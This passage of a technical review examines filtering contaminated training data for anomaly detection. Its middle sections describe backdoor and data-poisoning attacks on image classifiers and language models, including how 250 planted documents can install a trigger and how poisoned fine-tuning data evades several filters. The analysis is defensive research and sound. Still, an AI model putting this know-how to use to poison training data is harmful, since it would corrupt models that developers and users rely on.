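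At 5% contamination, dropping suspected anomalies without checking them produces more than three times the intended false-alarm rate, even though the method used the true contamination ratio. It makes many more detections, but its threshold is far too low. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that at least half of the dropped examples were normal. Those normal examples were the highest-scoring ones, which determine where the threshold should be.

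Checking 50 suspected anomalies gives most of the benefit of a fully clean reference set. If the 50 labels go to random examples instead, no example ever triggers an alert at this target, because the smallest possible p-value with at most 50 reference examples is about 2%.

Bashari and colleagues prove that checking suspects keeps the false-alarm rate close to the target if the number of checks is at most about the target rate times the size of the reference set. For 50 checks and a 1% target, the reference set needs about 5,000 examples. On a dataset of space shuttle readings, the method still met its target with more checks than this limit. But as the share of anomalies rose in both the reference set and the training data, the detector ranked the reference examples less well, and the person checking the top 50 found a smaller share of the anomalies.

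These results also apply to a bank that refines its training data. If the bank sets its alert threshold using only the payments the filter kept, its most unusual legitimate payments will be missing from the reference set, and it should expect more false alarms than it planned for. It would do better to set aside some payments before refinement, check the most suspicious of them by hand, and calibrate on that set.

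## Anomalies planted on purpose

In most of the experiments so far, anomalies entered the training data by accident or at random. An attacker who can add training examples can choose ones that look normal, which undermines the assumption that anomalies score high. If there are very few of them, a filter may have to discard a lot of good data to catch them. Similar examples also reinforce one another during training.

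### Attack readings that look normal

Ozbek and colleagues compared two ways of adding recorded attack readings to normal training data from a water-treatment testbed. One drew the readings at random, and the other took those closest to the average normal reading, as an intruder trying to avoid detection might. A third test added noise to normal readings, which had little effect at the one strength they tried. The contamination levels were 1, 3, 5 and 10% of the clean training set, and they used clean labelled data to choose each detector's threshold.

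| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder (30 readings at a time) | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.813 | 0.045 |
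| Histograms of each sensor | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum Covariance Determinant | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors that did best on clean data lost the most performance when anomalies were planted in the training data. Minimum Covariance Determinant is the only one that excludes the most distant examples from its fit, yet it lost more than PCA, which fits all the examples.

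At low contamination levels, planting random readings did more damage than planting similar-looking ones. With 1% random contamination, the F1 of k-nearest neighbours fell from 0.848 to about 0.335. Similar-looking readings severely damaged the neighbour-based detectors only at 10%.

The size of the attack pool probably explains this. The training data contained about 277,000 normal readings, and there were about 38,000 attack readings to draw from. At 1%, both methods added about 7% of the pool. The random method's selection was spread over every kind of attack, while the other method added the readings nearest to normal, which can hide only similar attacks. At 10%, both methods added 72% of the pool, so both covered most attacks.

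The experiment doesn't show that looking normal is a weak strategy, since Ozbek and colleagues describe their rule as a simple heuristic and not a worst case. They also cite 2009 work in which Rubinstein and colleagues distorted PCA-based detectors with data designed for the purpose, so PCA's stability here may not hold against a more capable attacker.

### Spectral signatures

A backdoor attack plants training examples that teach a model a hidden rule. In image classification, the planted images carry a small mark, called the trigger, and a wrong label. The trained model gives the attacker's chosen label to images with the trigger but classifies ordinary images correctly, so testing it on ordinary images doesn't reveal the attack.

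Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter much like refinement:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, record the network's internal features for every training image and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
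5. Drop the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of planted ones, and retrain from scratch.

If planted images make up a fraction ε of a class and their mean lies at a distance d from the mean of the other images, they add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two means. When d is large enough, the main direction of variation points towards the planted group. The same added variance causes the masking bound of the previous section, but here it reveals the planted group, because the score doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

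Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If 10% of the class is planted, d must be at least 7.7σ. At 5% it must be 11σ, and at 1% it must be 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with less separation. But the guarantee becomes harder to meet as planted images get rarer.

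The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. In eight attacks with 250 planted images each, one round of filtering removed every planted image in four cases and left 57, 24, 10 and 7 in the others. After retraining, the trigger worked at most one percentage point more often than on a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images never fell by more than 0.3 points.

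The defender doesn't know which class contains the planted images, so the published algorithm drops images from every class. With 250 planted images, it drops 375 from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at most 6.7% of those are planted. The results here still supported the third premise of refinement, that losing some normal examples does little harm.

The method needs features from a network that has already learned the backdoor. When Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels, the signal was too weak. The wrong labels probably matter, because the network has to detect the trigger to predict them. In a contaminated anomaly-detection set, every example has the same label, so the network can predict the labels without distinguishing planted examples from the rest.

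The method has had mixed results since. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues found that it identified planted images well for two of six attacks and poorly for the other four, whose triggers covered the whole image. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed that planted and clean examples separate in a network's features for many known attacks, but presented attacks that avoid this separation. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested spectral signatures, Isolation Forest and other filters on data for fine-tuning language models, and reports that poisoning can survive them. Other defences still use the method as a component. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for example, uses it to pick out suspicious examples when several parties train a model without pooling their data.

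*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a general reason for these failures. Detecting planted examples is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. Every defence therefore makes such assumptions, and an attacker who knows them can try to violate them.

### When the network learns the planted examples first

Refinement often relies on a network fitting the normal majority before the anomalies. Planted examples can reverse this order, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% planted images, using nine different attacks, and tracked the loss separately for clean and planted images. In all nine, the loss on planted images fell much faster during the first few epochs, and in six it was nearly zero after two epochs.

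A rule that treats low-loss examples as clean therefore keeps the planted ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training images are contaminated, and their losses are either all lower or all higher than those of the clean images. The table shows the contamination ratio after dropping 200 images.

| Rule | Contaminated images learned first | Contaminated images learned last |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 200 highest losses | 12.5% | 0% |
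| Drop the 200 lowest losses | 0% | 12.5% |

Each rule removes every anomaly in one case and raises the proportion of anomalies in the other, and a user without labels doesn't know which case applies. Dropping 200 images from each end would remove the anomalies in either case, but it would also remove 300 of the 900 clean images.

This seems to conflict with Shen and Sanghavi's result that keeping low-loss examples, with early stopping, removed most planted images. The amount of planted data may explain some of the difference, since Li and colleagues found that the loss on planted images falls faster when there are more of them. They also point out that earlier evidence that networks learn clean examples first covered only BadNets, a simple attack. The type of attack can't be the whole explanation, because in their experiments the network also learned the BadNets images first.

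Simply dropping low-loss examples isn't a reliable defence either. Some planted images keep a high loss, and a few attacks work with only 50 or 100 images. By about epoch 20, many clean images also have a low loss. Li and colleagues' method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore widens the gap first. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the loss ℓ of each example with

sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ.

An example with a loss of 0.7 trains as usual, but a loss of 0.4 counts as −0.4, so training pushes it back up. The losses of clean examples hover around 0.5, while those of planted examples fall so fast that they tend to drop well below it. The method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, then spends the remaining epochs training normally on the other 99% and raising the loss on the isolated 1%. Latent Outlier Exposure also gives its suspects a negative weight, but here the suspects are the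 examples that look most normal.

On average across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the trigger's success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% and raised accuracy on clean images from 83.6% to 84.8%. On data with no planted images, it lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4%. It was weakest against an attack that combines features of ordinary images, and that attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of using the isolated examples, this time isolating 20% of the data. Dropping these examples and retraining from scratch cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 11.2%, while continuing to train the same network without them left it at 99.1%. A refinement loop that keeps the network's weights from one round to the next could therefore preserve a backdoor even after removing the examples that caused it.

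Language models show the same inversion. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested whether high loss identifies planted examples after two epochs of fine-tuning. On three datasets the AUC was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, so the filter ranked nearly every planted example as more normal than nearly every clean one. Reversing the ranking would have separated the two groups almost perfectly in this test, but a defender would have to know to reverse it.

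Other automatic ways to find clean data have similar problems. *SAGE* (2026) reports that an earlier study on CIFAR-10 tried five criteria for selecting a clean subset, and that none was precise enough and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* presents its method as protection against both deliberate poisoning and accidental contamination, but the method compares how examples behave early in training and assumes that anomalies will be sparse in that comparison. Near-identical planted examples would probably behave alike and form a dense group instead.

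### 250 documents among billions of words

Developers pretrain language models on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of training data per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

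The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

Inlier priority doesn't help here, probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. Clean examples are the majority, but training on them doesn't push the network to unlearn what should follow the trigger.

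The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Suppose a filter removes the most suspicious 1% of all tokens and, at best, catches every planted document. The cost in clean text is then:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Tokens removed | Clean tokens discarded per poisoned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 120 million | 285 |
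| 2 billion | 40 billion | 400 million | 951 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.4 billion | 3,332 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.6 billion | 6,190 |

Losing 1% of the text might do little harm, but the filter would remove the text it scores as most unusual, which could include most of the text in a rare language or on an obscure subject. The filter also needs high recall. To reduce 250 planted documents to 100, which were too few for the attack to work, it has to catch at least 60% of them, and a larger share if the attacker plants more.

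The practical threat is uncertain because Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The gibberish documents Souly and colleagues used would also be fairly easy to spot, but a defender can't count on other poisoned documents being as obvious.

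Existing quality filters for pretraining data aren't designed to catch plausible but wrong material. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected output from a service that sends deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' web crawlers. They checked a sample by hand and found defects such as broken logic in 66.5% of the code files. Yet the filters of a public pipeline for code data, which mainly check a file's form and not its correctness, passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub.

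Language models weren't a good substitute for the human checkers. Given the same criteria, six models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with the human verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans scored 0.92 for agreement with one another.

### Filters for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so a defender can examine each example more closely, but ordinary anomaly detectors still do badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge to data containing planted examples that read like normal, relevant answers. Most configurations detected none of the planted examples.

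Filters built around a specific effect of poisoning do much better, at least on the attacks in their own tests. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at how each example, taken alone, would change the model's final layer. The change is a large matrix, and they measure how evenly it spreads over different directions. They take its 16 largest singular values, which give the size of the change in each direction, rescale them to sum to 1, and compute

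H = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 16.

H is 0 if a single direction accounts for the whole change and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. Planted examples tend to score higher, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model having to learn the trigger from them as well as the ordinary task. The cutoff is the dip between the two peaks in the score distribution, so the method needs neither labels nor an assumed ratio of planted examples.

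The tests used the model Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four attacks, and 10% of the examples were planted. GraCeFul and CUBE are earlier filters that group examples into clusters.

| Filter | Recall, WebQA | F1, WebQA | Recall, other three datasets | F1, other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 70–73 | 100% | 97–100 |
| GraCeFul | 89–90% | 94–95 | 98–100% | 99–100 |
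| CUBE | 100% | 49–53 | 98–100% | 31–71 |

GradSentry caught every planted example, but its F1 of about 71 on WebQA means that nearly half of the examples it dropped there were clean. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the planted examples on WebQA, but the trigger still never worked after training, so perfect recall wasn't necessary in this test.

GradSentry also worked when up to 90% of the data were planted, where the clustering filters failed. It scores each example separately, so it doesn't rely on the first premise of refinement, that anomalies are few. Its F1 averaged 82.4 when at most 5% of the examples were planted, compared with 98.8 when more than half were. In every attack, the planted examples taught the model to add the same fixed response, so these results may not hold for attacks with subtler goals.

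Results for the same filter can differ sharply between papers. *ProtegoFed* (2026), which shares its first author with GradSentry, reports that CUBE had zero recall in most cases. The difference may be because several parties trained a model together in that test. ProtegoFed's own filter found at least 99% of the planted examples even in one of its harder cases.

Similarity to other examples can also be a sign that an example was planted. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups responses by the words they use and finds that planted responses cluster more tightly than clean ones.

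*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranks a text-summarisation model's training examples by their estimated influence on the model, then checks the behaviour of the top candidates. With 10% contamination, it reports precision above 88% and recall above 86%. For data that combine images and text, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average recall of 98.4% over 19 poisoned datasets, while wrongly dropping 5.4% of the clean examples. Three rival filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% recall.

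A false-positive rate that is tolerable when 10% of the data are planted would waste a great deal of clean data in pretraining, where almost none are planted. If a filter matched TraceGuard's average rates on the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining text, it would discard about 14 billion clean tokens to remove some 413,000 poisoned ones, or about 34,000 clean tokens for each poisoned one.

Openly harmful text is easier to filter, because people can recognise and label it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) trained one of its filters on 10,000 expert-annotated examples. Labelling helps much less against a backdoor whose planted documents look harmless to the people checking them.

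## What the experiments show about the gains

Nearly every paper that proposes a refinement method reports gains over blind training, from a fraction of a point of AUC to more than 20 points. Much of that range comes from the experimental setup, especially whether the test anomalies also appear in the training set, how the experimenters make the contaminating anomalies, whether they give the method the true contamination ratio, and whether they use labels to choose its settings.

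### Testing on anomalies the detector has already seen

The factory-image datasets MVTec AD and VisA have clean training sets, so anyone who wants a contaminated one has to add defective images from the test set. *SoftPatch+* (2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The added images also stay in the test set in an overlapping evaluation, like those described earlier, and are removed from it in a no-overlap evaluation.

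The no-overlap version runs short of defective images as contamination rises. VisA has 8,659 clean training images and 1,200 defective images, so 10% contamination uses about 960 of the defective ones and leaves around 20 per product for testing.

Overlap can produce a large gain on its own. At 10% contamination, about 400 of MVTec AD's 1,258 defective test images are also in the training set. Suppose a detector memorises all 400 and scores them below every normal image, but scores the other 68% above every normal image. Its AUC would be 68. A filter that removed the 400 images from training would raise the AUC to 100 without improving detection of any other defect. Blindly trained PatchCore had an AUC of 77.2 in McIntosh and Albu's overlapping test, so memorised images could account for its whole loss in AUC.

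McIntosh and Albu accept that ordinary detectors do almost as well as contamination-tolerant ones when the anomalous training images are not reused for testing. They attribute this to the small size of these datasets and expect a detector in long use to meet recurring defects. That is a fair reason to test on recurring anomalies, but testing on the same photographs is an extreme form of recurrence, since no new scratch matches an old one pixel for pixel.

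Filtering can still help when the training and test sets share no anomalous images. Yoon and colleagues removed the contaminating images from their MVTec AD test set and gained 4.9 points. McIntosh and Albu's filter gained an average of 17.1 points on the same dataset with overlap. The two teams used different detectors, so overlap is probably not the only reason for the difference.

Experimenters can also create overlap by accident. Bershtman and Cohen found that the official code of the ADBench benchmark copies the examples in its twelve smallest datasets before splitting them into training and test sets. If a dataset contains two copies of each example and 70% of the data goes into training, a test example has a 70% chance of having a copy there. With five copies of each, the chance is 99%. A copy in the training set makes a normal test example look perfectly normal to a nearest-neighbour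 detector, and if the training set is contaminated, the same can happen to an anomaly. Bershtman and Cohen removed the copies, but other researchers' results with the original code may be unreliable on those twelve datasets.

### Contaminants made from test anomalies

On MVTec AD and their 30 tabular datasets, Qiu and colleagues contaminated the training data with noisy versions of test anomalies instead of exact copies. They added random noise to each feature, with a variance equal to that feature's variance among the anomalies. They chose such strong noise to limit how much information about the test set leaks into the training set.

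The noisy copies still leak some information about the test anomalies. If a feature has variance σ² among the anomalies, its noisy copy has variance 2σ², and the correlation between the two is σ²/(σ·√2σ), or about 0.71. A method that trains against the points it flags as anomalies therefore learns roughly where the test anomalies lie.

The noise also makes the contaminants easier to find. Let D be the distance between the centres of the normal data and the anomalies, and V the anomalies' total variance over all features. The average squared distance from the normal centre is D² + V for a real anomaly and D² + 2V for a noisy copy. If D² equals V, the copies lie about 22% further out than real anomalies. A filter that works well on the copies may do worse on frauds that really went unnoticed, probably because they looked ordinary.

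Zhou and colleagues also draw their contaminating anomalies from the test anomalies. They attribute ordinary detectors' drop in performance to test anomalies that resemble the contaminating ones, a problem that this set-up makes more likely.

### Settings that someone chose with labels

Qiu and colleagues gave their method the true contamination ratio in the main experiments, and Yoon and colleagues used twice the true ratio. A wrong ratio usually lowers performance by a point or a few points. Real users would see this loss, but the published averages don't include it.

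Other settings raise the same problem. McIntosh and Albu compared different numbers of bags by AUC on the same contaminated test for which they report results, and two bags scored ten points lower than four. A factory without labelled defects couldn't make this comparison.

Using test labels during training can also inflate the results of blind training. McIntosh and Albu report that the public code for several rival detectors uses test results to decide when to stop training or which version of the network to keep. Stopping at the best test score could end training just before the network memorises the anomalies. They removed this step from the detectors they compared. They left out the image results for DMAD, a video detector, because it could no longer match its published results on images without the step.

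Uneven tuning can also distort a ranking. When Ozbek and colleagues compared blindly trained detectors on water-treatment data, PCA and the one-class support vector machine were among those that contamination harmed least. They were also the only classical detectors the team tuned, so better settings may explain part of their stability.

An F1 score depends on the threshold. In the earlier example, with frauds ranked 1st, 3rd and 10th, a bank that investigates the top five payments gets an F1 of 0.5. An experimenter who tries every threshold and reports the best score gets 0.67, by stopping after the third payment.

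The make-up of the test set also affects F1, according to *Anomaly Detection* (2021). Suppose a bank has 10,000 payments, 500 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 80% of frauds and flags 5% of legitimate payments. If the test set is a random 30% of all payments, F1 is 0.58. If it is 30% of the legitimate payments plus all the frauds, the usual split for clean training, F1 is 0.77. The detector is the same in both cases, so an F1 from an experiment with clean training is a poor basis for judging an F1 from one with contaminated training.

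### CleanCon

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues published a test that avoids most of these problems. Their filter, CleanCon, uses no labels or assumed ratio, and the contaminating images never appear in the test set.

Chae and colleagues started from a weakness in how PatchCore chooses the patches it stores. The detector repeatedly adds the patch furthest from those already in its memory, so that the memory covers as many kinds of patch as possible. This favours rare patches, including defective ones. When the researchers made 5% of the training images defective, only about 0.4% of all patches on MVTec AD showed a defect. But a memory holding 1% of all patches contained 16 to 41% of the defective ones, depending on the dataset and features, whereas random selection would have stored about 1% of them.

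CleanCon changes which images may supply patches:

1. It draws 20 random samples, each containing 20% of the training images.
2. It compares each patch with every sample that doesn't contain its image. In each sample it finds the five nearest patches, takes their weighted average, and measures how far the patch is from that average.
3. It takes the median of these distances over the samples, and averages the result over several depths of the network.
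4. An image's score is the mean of its highest 0.5% of patch scores, about four patches out of 784.
5. It keeps the half of the images with the lowest scores and lets the detector build its memory from them as usual.

The median in step 3 gives some protection when defects resemble each other. If a defect resembles m others, a sample contains at least one of them with probability about 1 − 0.8^m. This probability first exceeds one half at m = 4, so a defect needs roughly four lookalikes to go undetected. Each product in MVTec AD had about 13 defective training images.

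The final memory is the same size with and without the filter. Otherwise, the filter would also make the memory smaller, and a difference in results could come from either change.

Chae and colleagues tested PatchCore with features from an older pretrained network, and ProCon, a related detector, with features from the newer DINOv2. They ran each detector on MVTec AD and VisA with three different sets of contaminating images, which makes 12 comparisons. Their main metric, average precision for individual pixels, measures how well a detector locates defects. The table shows its mean over the three sets, with the share of the memory that showed defects in brackets.

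| Data and detector | No filter | 90% of images kept | 80% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, PatchCore | 57.7 (6.5%) | – | 62.1 (0.009%) | 61.1 (0%) |
| MVTec AD, ProCon | 69.3 (9.5%) | 73.1 (0.037%) | 73.1 (0.010%) | 72.6 (0%) |
| VisA, PatchCore | 39.3 (3.7%) | 40.5 (0.146%) | 40.6 (0.046%) | 39.7 (0.003%) |
| VisA, ProCon | 47.3 (4.7%) | 53.2 (0.095%) | 53.9 (0.027%) | 51.6 (0.002%) |

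The standard filter, which keeps 50% of the images, cut contamination of the memory to about zero and raised average precision in all 12 comparisons. Filtering can therefore help without overlap, at least for locating defects. The claim that ordinary detectors do almost as well without overlap may hold mainly for deciding whether an image has a defect, where many detectors already score close to 100.

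These averages cover 27 products. When each product is counted separately, the filter raised average precision in 89 of 162 cases, including only 13 of the 36 for PatchCore on VisA.

### Why the cleanest memory is not the best

Keeping 80% of the images beat keeping 50% in all 12 comparisons, although it left more defects in the memory in 11 of them. In the twelfth, neither memory contained any defects.

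In the table, using any filter removes defects that fill 4 to 10% of the memory, and almost no harm remains after that. Keeping 50% of the images instead of 80% removes at most about five more defective patches in every 10,000, and it discards three eighths of the remaining images, nearly all of them normal.

A purer memory can make detection worse, because purity depends only on how few defects the memory contains, not on which normal examples it lacks. For example, suppose that 5% of normal metal parts have a weld seam. If the memory holds only smooth metal, the detector scores every seam as more anomalous than every real defect, which lowers its AUC by five points. If the memory holds smooth metal, seams and one scratch, the detector may miss the 2% of defects that resemble the scratch, which lowers its AUC by at most two points.

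This explanation is plausible, but Chae and colleagues' evidence for it is indirect. When they spread a memory of the same size over more normal images, the share of normal images contributing at least one patch rose by 21 percentage points, but average precision fell slightly, by 0.14 points. So the number of contributing normal images can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that it may matter which images contribute and how their patches are arranged.

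Other results also show that a cleaner memory doesn't always mean better detection. Chae and colleagues built a version of SoftPatch into the same two detectors, PatchCore and ProCon. With PatchCore on VisA, 0.108% of the patches in memory were defective after SoftPatch's filtering and 0.006% after CleanCon's, yet SoftPatch had the higher average precision, 41.5 against 40.1. CleanCon had the higher average precision in the other five comparisons. SoftPatch's rule had the higher image-level AUC in all three PatchCore comparisons, and CleanCon did in all three ProCon comparisons.

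The advantage of 80% over 50% is also less solid for PatchCore on VisA. It averages 0.9 points there, but excluding one circuit board, pcb4, turns it into a loss of 0.2 points. A user without labels also wouldn't know that 80% was the better choice. When Chae and colleagues used the data to set how many images to keep, the result beat the 50% rule by 0.6 points at 5% contamination but fell 2.1 points short at 10%.

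### Six remedies on machine data

Papers that propose a method usually compare it with rival methods that its inventors had less reason to tune. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (2026), Donné, Davis and colleagues compared six remedies on four machine-health datasets: readings from 28 servers, failures of the air-pressure system in Scania trucks, wear in a ship's propulsion system, and bearings run until they failed. One of the six is their own earlier method, which gives suspected anomalies less weight, so the comparison isn't entirely independent.

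They gave the three refinement methods the same simple autoencoder, so that differences between them would reflect how each one handles suspects. They chose the settings with labelled data. Each detector then trained on all the examples, including the ones used for testing, but without their labels. These are average precisions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Servers | Trucks | Ship | Mean |
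|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Yoon and colleagues' filter, which drops suspects | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Ulmer and colleagues' method, which compares errors in and out of training | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Donné and colleagues' weighting | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Robust deep autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
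| READ, which learns to select a subset | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| READ with 5% labelled clean data | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the plain autoencoder does as well as the best refinement method, but results vary widely between datasets. Yoon and colleagues' filter gains 0.10 on the trucks and loses 0.15 on the ship, while Ulmer and colleagues' method loses more than 0.10 on the trucks and gains about 0.15 on the ship.

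The bearings have no labels for wear, so Donné and colleagues checked whether each bearing's anomaly score rose steadily until the bearing failed. On two of the three groups of bearings, all three refinement methods improved on the plain autoencoder. The weighting method raised the measure of steadiness from 0.35 to 0.70 on one of these groups. On the third group, all six remedies did worse than the plain autoencoder, but the results varied so much between bearings that this may be chance.

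Donné and colleagues suggest that lowering the weights of suspected anomalies suits gradual wear, which has no clear boundary between normal and abnormal, while dropping them suits sudden faults. The results for dropping on the ship data fit this suggestion, but the weighting method only matched the autoencoder there. Four datasets are too few to settle whether the suggestion is right.

A second experiment used separate test data and raised the contamination by discarding normal training examples. On the truck data, as contamination rose from 1.7% to 45.9%, the autoencoder lost 55% of its average precision, the weighting method lost 47% and Isolation Forest lost 14%, while Yoon and colleagues' filter gained 8.5%. On the server data, when contamination reached 61%, the autoencoder lost 29% and the three refinement methods lost 23 to 27%, so refinement helped little.

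This design changes both the share of anomalies and the amount of normal data. To reach 45.9% anomalies on the trucks, Donné and colleagues had to discard about 98% of the normal examples, and an autoencoder may get worse with so little normal data even if the training set contains no anomalies.

The researchers also examined why contamination hurt some servers more than others. For each server, they divided the average distance between normal examples by the average distance between anomalies, so a high value means the anomalies are tightly bunched relative to the normal examples. Contamination tended to reduce the autoencoder's performance more on servers with scattered anomalies. The correlation was 0.40, so bunching accounts for about 16% of the variation in the size of the drop.

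This seems to contradict the earlier argument that scattered anomalies do little harm. The kind of detector may explain it, since a cluster of near-identical frauds can make a nearest-neighbour detector fail completely, while an autoencoder that trains on scattered anomalies may learn to reconstruct many unusual things. Or bunched anomalies may have already done their damage at the initial 4.5%, so the detector's performance had less room to fall. Donné and colleagues point out that the measure also doesn't account for how close the anomalies are to the normal data.

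Training took much longer with refinement. On the servers, the autoencoder took 42 seconds to train, Yoon and colleagues' filter took 156 and the weighting method took 607. Isolation Forest took less than one second.

### Tables, time series and ultrasound

In Bershtman and Cohen's comparison of 18 detectors on contaminated tables, the best existing method was Isolation Forest, with an AUC of 76.4. It makes no attempt to find the hidden anomalies. On Donné and colleagues' data it did worse than the plain autoencoder in all three columns, so it isn't a safe default either.

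The two detectors Bershtman and Cohen proposed did better, at 79.7 and 80.0. Both measure distances to the nearest training examples, using features from TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables. They also weaken suspects without dropping them. If example i lies a_i standard deviations further from its neighbours than average, it gets a trust weight

w_i = exp(−λ·a_i),

and the detector divides every distance to it by w_i. With λ = 1, an example one standard deviation more isolated than average has a weight of 0.37, so a new payment right beside it counts as 2.7 times as far away. A hidden fraud then does less to make the next fraud look normal. The weights averaged 0.70 for hidden anomalies and 1.16 for normal examples.

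This step added 2.8 points of AUC, half of the improvement over using the network's features directly. When Bershtman and Cohen controlled the contamination, the gain was 0.1 points at 2% contamination and 2.0 points at 20%. They tested their settings on the same datasets they report, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should, but the results changed little over a wide range of settings. They also used one configuration for clean data and another for contaminated data, but a bank wouldn't know which kind it had.

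Some time-series benchmarks contain anomalies in their training data. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports them in 122 of the 259 series in the Yahoo benchmark and in about 74% of the training windows in the TODS benchmark. Even a small share of anomalous readings can contaminate most windows. If 1% of readings are anomalous at random and a window holds 100 readings, about 63% of windows contain at least one. A filter that drops whole windows would then have to discard most of the data. Comparing these benchmarks with clean ones doesn't isolate the harm the anomalies do, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. In a separate test with controlled contamination, three of the four metrics fell noticeably and the other stayed fairly stable.

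In *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Riedenauer, Kienzle and colleagues (2026) compared a large training set with a smaller, cleaner one. The large set has 178,187 ultrasound images that look normal, though some may show disease. The small set has the 6,536 images from sources whose documentation supports that they are normal. No model guessed any labels, so the comparison tests the trade-off behind refinement, not refinement itself.

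Six versions of existing detectors were trained on both sets and tested on how well they located abnormalities in thyroid, breast and liver images. The large set gave the higher AUC in 12 of the 18 comparisons, the small set in four, and two were ties. The best detector on liver images scored 83 with the large set and 77 with the small one. The comparison is coarse, because the small set has no images of some parts of the body and 89% of the large set is children's heart scans. Still, it suggests that discarding most of the data to make it purer can hurt detection more than it helps.

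### The cost on clean data

In the tests described earlier, dropping examples from clean image data reduced AUC by up to 4.6 points. CleanCon's 50% rule lowered pixel-level average precision by 0.9 points on six clean product categories.

Filtering doesn't always hurt performance. On clean surveillance video, McIntosh and Albu's filter raised the AUC from 94.4 to 94.8, perhaps because it removed clips that were normal but unlike the rest.

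Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how likely contamination is. On MVTec AD, CleanCon gains about 3.3 points of average precision at 5% contamination and loses 0.9 on clean data. If a factory knew only that its data were either clean or 5% contaminated, filtering would raise expected average precision when the chance of contamination was above 0.9/(0.9 + 3.3), or about one in five. The same calculation for McIntosh and Albu's filter gave one in eleven, but with 10% contamination and an overlapping test set.

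At around 2% contamination, the benefit can be close to zero. Bershtman and Cohen gained 0.1 points there, and Safarov and colleagues' filter made no real difference on VisA. The contamination ratio alone doesn't determine the benefit, as the nearest-neighbour detector's failure on http showed.

### Where refinement failed to beat blind training

The table counts wins and failures in the tests that allow a direct comparison. A win of 0.1 points counts the same as a win of 20 points.

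| Test | Contamination | Test anomalies also in training? | Better than blind training | Equal or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, dropping suspects, 30 tables and two detectors | 10% | as noisy copies | 50 | 10 |
| Qiu and colleagues, dropping suspects, video | 10, 20 and 30% | no | 1 | 2 |
| Donné and colleagues, three refinement methods, six tests each | natural | yes | 10 | 8 |
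| Livernoche and colleagues' filter, average precision of five detectors | natural | yes | 4 | 1 |
| McIntosh and Albu, eight detectors | 10% | yes | 8 | 0 |
| McIntosh and Albu, eight detectors | 0% | – | 0 | 8 |
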